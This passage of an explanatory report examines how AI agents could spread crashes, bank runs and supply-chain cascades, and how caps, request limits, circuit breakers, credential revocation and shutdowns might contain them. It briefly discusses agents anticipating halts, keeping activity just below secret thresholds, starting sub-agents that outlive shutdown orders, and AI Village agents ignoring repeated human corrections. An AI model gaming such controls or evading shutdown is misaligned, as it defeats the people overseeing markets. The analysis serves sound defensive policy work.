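An agent can read an exchange's published rules, and if it estimates how much it could lose by being unable to trade, it might decide to sell before a halt. The agents in Hansen and Lee's experiment rarely considered what other traders knew, which is a reason to doubt that they would do this unprompted. But many of them herded once they were told that herding was profitable, so a developer's instructions to protect the customer from being trapped could be enough to make an agent sell early.

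Agents might also learn to sell just before halts without any instruction. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that train models directly on trading rewards. If selling before halts raised profits during training, a model could learn to do it even if nobody had described a halt to it. This is more likely with rules that fire often. The US market-wide halt fired four times in 2020, which gives a model very little to learn from, whereas Korea's sidecars fired 43 times in seven months.

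Trading halts sometimes trigger too quickly for agents to sell ahead of them. An agent that needs four minutes to decide can't sell before a halt that triggers after one bad minute, unless it acts on earlier and weaker signs of trouble.

Designers of me-too traders should worry about the loss limit, because an agent that has learned to sell at a 2.9 percent loss, just before the limit locks it in, would behave almost exactly like the stop-loss rule that halved the price in the simulation. A limit that is safe when agents are unaware of it could become unsafe once they anticipate it. Researchers could easily test this in Wang and Saxena's market by telling half the agents where the limit is and comparing how often the two groups sell as they approach it.

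### What authorities are considering

Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden also raised the possibility of building public policy objectives into the agents' goals, and said that having a person approve every action was unlikely to be realistic.

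Stock markets already have a rule that halts trading for everyone. A new rule would add something only if it acted sooner or halted only the AI agents. To halt only the agents, an exchange would need to know which orders came from them. A regulator would also have to decide whether the models were at fault or were responding correctly to bad news. Ren and colleagues found that none of the studies they reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single trading decision, so a regulator would struggle to make that judgment during a 15-minute halt.

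The halt would also give the agents time to reconsider, but they might not use it as people do. An agent with a four-minute cycle could reconsider three times in 15 minutes. In Wang and Saxena's tests, the DeepSeek model sold on the false report every time they asked it, so more time would probably not change its decision unless a correction arrived. Companies and exchanges therefore have a reason to use a halt to publish confirmed information in a form that agents can read.

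Some of the missing evidence may come from *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) was still running with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank in June 2026. The project will compare asset managers that follow fixed rules with ones based on language models in a simulated market, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. Because it studies how managers divide money among investments, it may provide more evidence about slow crowding into the same assets than about crashes that last minutes.

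The Bank of England was concerned about AI trading before today's agents existed. In the 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep*, Hall, then an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, examined two ways firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability.

US rules have moved more slowly. Ren and colleagues note that US regulators' April 2026 guidance on managing financial models does not cover generative or agentic AI. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about AI trading agents, including some about herding.

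### Deposits that leave in minutes

A bank run could be harder to halt than a fall in share prices. Barr warned that agents acting for ordinary customers might move deposits automatically when they notice a better interest rate or signs of trouble at a bank. 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026) reports his concern that such a run could take only minutes, too fast for a bank to raise cash or regulators to step in. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) adds that even agents acting with their customers' permission could overwhelm traditional safeguards.

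Others think bank runs by AI agents are some way off. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, points to technical hurdles and to depositors' inertia. That inertia is a form of slack, and agents could remove it. Suppose a customer would lose $1,000 if a bank suspended withdrawals for a week, and would pay $50 to avoid the trouble of moving the money. Moving it makes sense only if the chance of a suspension is above 5 percent. If an agent charges $1 to do the job, moving makes sense above 0.1 percent. Agents could then start a run over a rumour that most people would ignore.

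Halting withdrawals would stop the money from leaving, but it would also confirm the fear that started the run. Depositors may need their money to pay rent or wages, whereas shareholders can often wait 15 minutes to sell. The prospect of a halt would also give agents a reason to withdraw sooner, and a stronger one than in a share market, because the first to withdraw get their deposits back in full. If only one bank stopped withdrawals, agents at similar banks might respond by moving their deposits.

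Closing every bank at once avoids that last problem. In March 1933 the government closed all US banks for about a week, and depositors brought back much of their cash when the banks reopened. But officials had used the time to decide which banks were sound enough to reopen. They could not do that during a halt of a few minutes, and a week-long halt would now stop most payments in the economy.

Slowing only the agents would damage confidence less. According to 信報財經新聞, Barr called for checks that a customer has agreed to each specific action, along with technical limits on what agents can do. A bank could hold any large transfer by an agent until the customer confirms it. This would restore some of the delay that agents remove, while customers could still withdraw money themselves. The check would have to apply every day, because if the bank switched it on in a crisis, every agent would learn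 that the bank was in trouble. EconoTimes reports that large banks have already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable permission, and the check would help with that too.

Such a check would not stop a run that customers wanted. If the bank were insolvent, most of them would confirm the transfer as soon as the message arrived. Deposit insurance reduces both the motive for a run and its speed, because insured customers have little reason to withdraw their money, provided their agents take the insurance into account.

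## How could AI agents outside markets be slowed or disconnected?

A bank can hold a transfer because the money has to pass through the bank. AI agents that restock shops, book travel or pay invoices deal with many companies at once, and often there is no bank or exchange in the middle that could stop them all.

In an invented example, a retailer has 20 purchasing agents, one for each region. Each normally orders 100 boxes of batteries a day at $50 a box, so together they order 2,000 boxes for $100,000. One morning, after the agents have placed the day's orders, a faulty data feed reports that batteries are about to run short. Each agent then orders another 100 boxes every ten minutes. The supplier's agent can't tell whether the extra orders come from a false alarm or a rise in sales. It orders three boxes from the manufacturer for every two extra boxes the retailer requests, in case demand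 keeps growing. The manufacturer's agent buys raw materials by the same rule.

If nobody notices for three hours, the retailer will have ordered 36,000 extra boxes for $1.8 million, enough for 18 days of normal sales. The supplier will have ordered 54,000, and the manufacturer will have bought materials for 81,000. In the branching model *n* is 1.5, and the cascade stops only when it reaches the end of the supply chain. By then the supplier's warehouse may also be empty, which would make the shortage real. Other retailers' agents would then find no batteries and start ordering more too.

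Companies have not yet built this whole chain. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) talked to companies for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, and found that few had deliberately connected agents to each other. Walmart already uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers.

### What each control would stop

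The table shows how many extra boxes the retailer's agents would order in three hours under different controls.

| Control | Extra boxes | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36,000 | Everything |
| Spending cap of $10,000 a day for each agent | 2,000 | Another 2,000 boxes each day until someone corrects the feed |
| Request limit of one order an hour for each agent | 6,000 | A single order for 600 boxes in place of six for 100 |
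| Delayed settlement, with four hours before an order becomes final | 36,000, but the retailer can cancel them all | Orders that the supplier's agent places in the meantime |
| Revoked credentials after 20 minutes | 4,000 | Orders already placed, and agents with other credentials |
| Supplier cut-off after 20 minutes | 4,000 from that supplier | Orders to other suppliers |

The spending cap does best because it works even if nobody notices the error. It limits how much one retailer can spend in a day, whatever caused the mistake, but not how much all retailers spend together. If ten retailers of the same size read the same faulty feed and each stays within its cap, orders to the supplier still double. The cap would also keep a retailer from stocking up in a real shortage.

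The request limit works like the token buckets that protect servers. It slows the buying to a sixth of its speed, which gives people time to find the error, but it also needs a limit on the size of each order.

Reid and colleagues recommend delays and cancellation periods for transactions between companies. In the battery example, these measures help everyone only if the supplier's agent also waits. If that agent orders from the manufacturer as soon as a provisional order arrives, the retailer can cancel and leave the supplier with 54,000 unwanted boxes. The retailer's agents must also count orders on hold as incoming stock. Otherwise they still find a shortage and order again, and the delay makes the problem worse.

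A credential is a digital proof that an agent may act for the retailer. Revoking it stops further orders only if suppliers check it at the moment of sale. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then realises during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. When agents deal with strangers on the open internet, no reliable way exists to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Some systems therefore issue credentials that expire quickly. If the credentials last an hour, the battery agents could keep buying for up to an hour after the retailer revoked them and order another 12,000 boxes. Revocation also stops the agents from buying everything else, including bread and milk.

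If a supplier cuts off purchasing agents, they may treat the refused orders as more evidence of a shortage, just as a suspension of withdrawals can confirm depositors' fears about a bank. The agents may then move to a second supplier, whose own agent suddenly receives many orders from a new customer. The first supplier could reduce this risk by saying in each refusal whether the customer has reached its limit or the stock has run out.

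### Breakers for a whole economy of agents

The retailer and its supplier can apply these controls themselves, but neither can see the rest of the market. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), proposes circuit breakers for an entire digital market in which agents trade. Their main worry is that many agents of limited ability could together do things that none could do alone, but the breakers would also apply to ordinary cascades.

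The response would start with higher transaction costs or request limits for the fastest agents or the most overactive parts of the market. In the most serious cases, the system would pause all non-essential agent activity. A halt would automatically trigger an analysis of the anomaly, and full activity would resume after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

The paper suggests several trigger measures but sets no thresholds for them. It also mentions "systemic risk indicators" in general. The table assesses how far anyone could measure the more specific triggers today.

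| Trigger | What someone could measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A rapid rise in transactions between agents | A company or marketplace can count them in its own logs | A count across platforms |
| Volatility | A marketplace can track its prices and order volumes | An agreed normal range, since a holiday sale can resemble a panic |
| One group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources | A cloud company can see what each account uses | A way to link accounts that act together |
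| The rate at which agents create new tools | A public directory can count new entries | Tools that companies keep private |

Linking accounts is difficult. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network with more than 1.5 million AI agents. Security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or about one for every 90 agents. A monitor that treated each agent as independent would badly underestimate how much a few owners controlled. Tool creation is easier to study. The UK's AI Security Institute found that signs of AI authorship on a common type of tool server rose from 6 percent in early 2025 to 62 percent a year later. A survey like that can show a trend but is too slow to trigger a breaker within minutes.

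The number of transactions is the most practical trigger at present. In the battery example, it would jump from 20 orders a day to 120 an hour, which any marketplace could detect. Orders might jump just as much on the morning of a big promotion, so a breaker would need to adjust for the season or start with a mild response.

Raising transaction costs may not slow agents enough. At one cent an order, the 20 battery agents would pay $1.20 an hour in fees while spending $600,000 on batteries. A small fee can discourage agents from sending thousands of messages, but not from placing a few large mistaken orders. A fee big enough to stop the battery orders would also stop many useful small purchases.

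Tomašev and colleagues also expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed threshold, and so want the triggers to change and stay secret. In Clapham's study of brief European trading interruptions, secrecy made no difference, but an AI agent could probe a threshold thousands of times. The operator could keep the trigger secret but publish what a pause would stop and how long it might last, so that retailers can prepare.

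A central breaker could also be attacked. The paper warns that people, or a powerful group of agents, could capture the market's control systems and disable them or use them as weapons. If a breaker responds to a surge in orders, an attacker could stop everyone else's business by faking a surge, without taking control of the breaker.

### A boundary around the agents

Another approach is to let agents trade freely among themselves but control what passes between them and the rest of the economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls the openness of this boundary its permeability, meaning how much events on one side can affect the other. A sealed economy of agents could not spread a crash to anyone else, but it would be useless, since people want agents to buy real goods and do real work.

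Their suggestions include a separate currency for agents, which would partly insulate other markets from very fast trading. Suppose the retailer's agents pay in credits, and an official exchange converts at most $200,000 of the retailer's money into credits each day. The agents could then buy up to 4,000 boxes, twice their usual 2,000. The individual spending caps have the same effect, but the currency limit would hold even if the retailer added 100 more agents. This arrangement resembles the direct-current links that loosely couple power grids.

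The limit fails if a supplier accepts ordinary dollars from agents, and a supplier that does so will win sales from those that don't. Tomašev and colleagues describe permeability as a collective property that no single participant controls, and they expect a large and very open agent economy to develop by accident unless people coordinate to prevent it.

Human approval at the boundary would be another safeguard, but in *Distributional AGI Safety* Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents could overwhelm the reviewers. The battery agents alone would send them 120 orders an hour. If each order took five minutes to check, one hour's orders would require ten hours of work.

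### Who could stop the agents?

Power grids can use frequency as a trigger and stock exchanges can use an index, but AI agents share no such measure and have no single operator. Reid and colleagues therefore sort controls by who can use them.

An organisation that runs all the agents can stop them, but it has to find them first. An agent can start other agents to help with a task, and these may keep running after it stops. The report recommends that a shutdown order pass automatically from each agent to those it started. Each agent should also have a maximum lifetime, so that any agent the order misses eventually stops on its own.

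When several organisations trade under shared rules, as on an online marketplace, control is divided among them. A retailer can stop its own agents but can't reverse an order that a supplier has accepted. The marketplace can see orders from every retailer, so it could detect a surge, delay settlement or suspend the agents involved. It needs to have the authority to do this before an emergency begins, along with rules for who pays when an order is cancelled.

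On the open internet, nobody can stop the whole cascade, but the retailer can limit its own agents and each supplier can refuse orders. Stopping more of it would require many platforms to act together, and Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had convened the operators to arrange this. They also think it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a wide halt. For example, if a platform stopped all battery orders for a day and the shortage turned out to be real, a hospital that ran out might sue.

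The law requires some firms to be able to stop their own systems. Since January 2018, European Union rules have required investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately, whether or not the algorithm uses AI. The EU's AI Act, which extends beyond finance, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. That duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Some high-risk systems may therefore not yet have a stop button. An agent that buys batteries would normally fall outside the high-risk category.

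A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down, but the governor vetoed it. Such a law would not have helped much with the batteries, because the agents belong to several companies and each may be following its instructions correctly.

### Websites that went offline on purpose

In October 2026 many organisations had to decide whether to disconnect before they knew if an attack would succeed. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites, let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers had found several bugs in 2024, but the developers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 researchers at the security company Calif used AI to help exploit them.

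The PHP developers had planned to publish a fix later in October. Details leaked on social media on the 20th and forced them to act sooner, according to *PHP2Shell漏洞風暴 BBC多個節目網頁暫時下線* (Alion, 2026). They announced the release about 18 hours ahead and published the fix at 14:00 UTC on the 21st. *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取* (Alion, 2026) reports that security agencies in Britain, the EU and the United States advised organisations that couldn't install the fix immediately to consider going offline.

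Many organisations took services offline. The Dutch government shut down several, including DigiD, which people use to log in to public services, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026). Banks in Japan went offline too. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, withdrew supporting services until it could update them safely, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026). Pages for BBC programmes such as *Doctor Who* also became unreachable, though the BBC reported that day that nobody had yet confirmed PHP was the cause.

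The disruption is hard to measure. EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026) records 3,195 user reports of problems with Wikipedia about an hour and a half after the fix came out. Wikimedia finished its maintenance nine hours later. The foundation did not link the reports to its work, although Alion, citing the BBC, attributes some users' loss of access to the precautions. The count also doesn't show how many people lost access or what they had been trying to do. Losing an encyclopedia article for a few hours does less harm than losing access to a bank or a government login for as long.

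The benefit is even harder to establish. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked. The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency. Later in the month, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that some attacks had succeeded, and by the 30th Whittaker judged that organisations had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

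Disconnection may have helped to avert it, but there are two other good explanations. Organisations around the world were installing the fix at the same time (Kerner, 2026, *PHP2Shell explained*), and the flaws were harder to exploit than people had feared. Disconnection also came late. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's finding that somebody attempted an attack on 17 October, four days before the websites went down. Any server attackers had entered by then would still have needed cleaning. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

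The Dutch response could help test whether going offline reduces break-ins, because many other countries reportedly took less drastic action. A fair comparison would need similar organisations that installed the fix equally quickly, only some of which went offline. It would also need a count of break-ins several months later, because an early count would miss intruders who stayed hidden.

The disconnections may have been sensible even if they prevented nothing. If going offline until the fix is in place costs an organisation $50,000 and a break-in would cost $5 million, disconnecting is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in during those hours is above 1 percent. Nobody knew on 21 October whether the chance was that high.

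### Keeping the service running

Some organisations had a third choice besides staying exposed and going offline. *How I Took PHP Offline Without Taking My Sites Down* (Croker, 2026) describes keeping a group of websites available without PHP while waiting for the danger to pass. A website can do this by showing stored copies of its pages, which visitors can still read, though they may not be able to log in, search or submit a form. Other administrators tried turning off only certain kinds of file upload, but a PHP developer quoted by Tsai warned that the update was the only real protection.

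The retailer needs a similar fallback, because its shelves will empty if the purchasing agents stop without a replacement. It could switch to a second AI company's model, but that model would read the same faulty feed and might make the same mistake. The second company might also lack spare capacity. If three AI companies each run at 70 percent of capacity and one pauses its service, the other two would each need 105 percent of their capacity to serve all its customers, split evenly. Cutting off one provider could then overload the others, as happens with power lines.

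A plain program would be safer. It could order whatever each shop sold on the same day a week earlier, without using an AI model or the shortage feed. It would misjudge holidays and heatwaves, but the shops would still have batteries. The retailer should regularly run one region on this program for a day, since an untried fallback may not work. For example, the program might need a password that the retailer revokes along with the agents' credentials.

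People can take over only some of the work. Suppose the retailer's agents manage 5,000 products and its five buyers can each check 200 a day. Together the buyers can check 1,000 a day, so someone has to choose in advance which products matter most. Reid and colleagues recommend leaving some decisions to people at all times, which keeps their skills fresh.

Pausing "non-essential" agents across a whole market requires the same choice about which agents are essential, but on a larger scale. Texas power companies cut off gas sites that power stations needed, and an operator could make a similar mistake by pausing an agent that orders packaging for a medicine factory. Companies also have to know where they depend on AI, and models can be hidden inside other companies' products. During the PHP emergency, a security expert told the BBC that finding every place where PHP was running was a major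 challenge for the same reason.

### Starting again

Switching the agents back on can restart the cascade if the false information is still there. Reid and colleagues describe how such information persisted in AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a digital workspace. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Pausing those agents for an hour would not have helped unless someone had also removed the file and corrected any notes the agents had saved about it.

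Tomašev and colleagues call for procedures to resume activity safely after an unnecessary halt, but don't specify the details. An orderly restart of the battery agents might go as follows.

1. Correct the shortage feed, and remove the false report from the agents' saved notes.
2. Cancel unwanted orders, and tell the supplier so that it can cancel its own.
3. Give the agents an accurate count of the stock they have and the deliveries still to come.
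4. Restart one region's agent with a low spending cap, and compare its orders with those of the plain program.
5. Restart the others in small groups, and raise the caps gradually.

The pause can create a surge in orders. If the agents are off for two days with no fallback, each may try to order three days' worth of batteries when it returns. The supplier would receive orders for 6,000 boxes instead of 2,000, and its agent would order 6,000 extra from the manufacturer, just as it did during the false alarm. If the retailer spreads the missing 4,000 boxes over eight days, its daily orders rise by only a quarter, which the supplier may be able to meet from stock. The retailer should also tell the supplier that it is catching up, so the supplier's agent does not count the increase as new demand.
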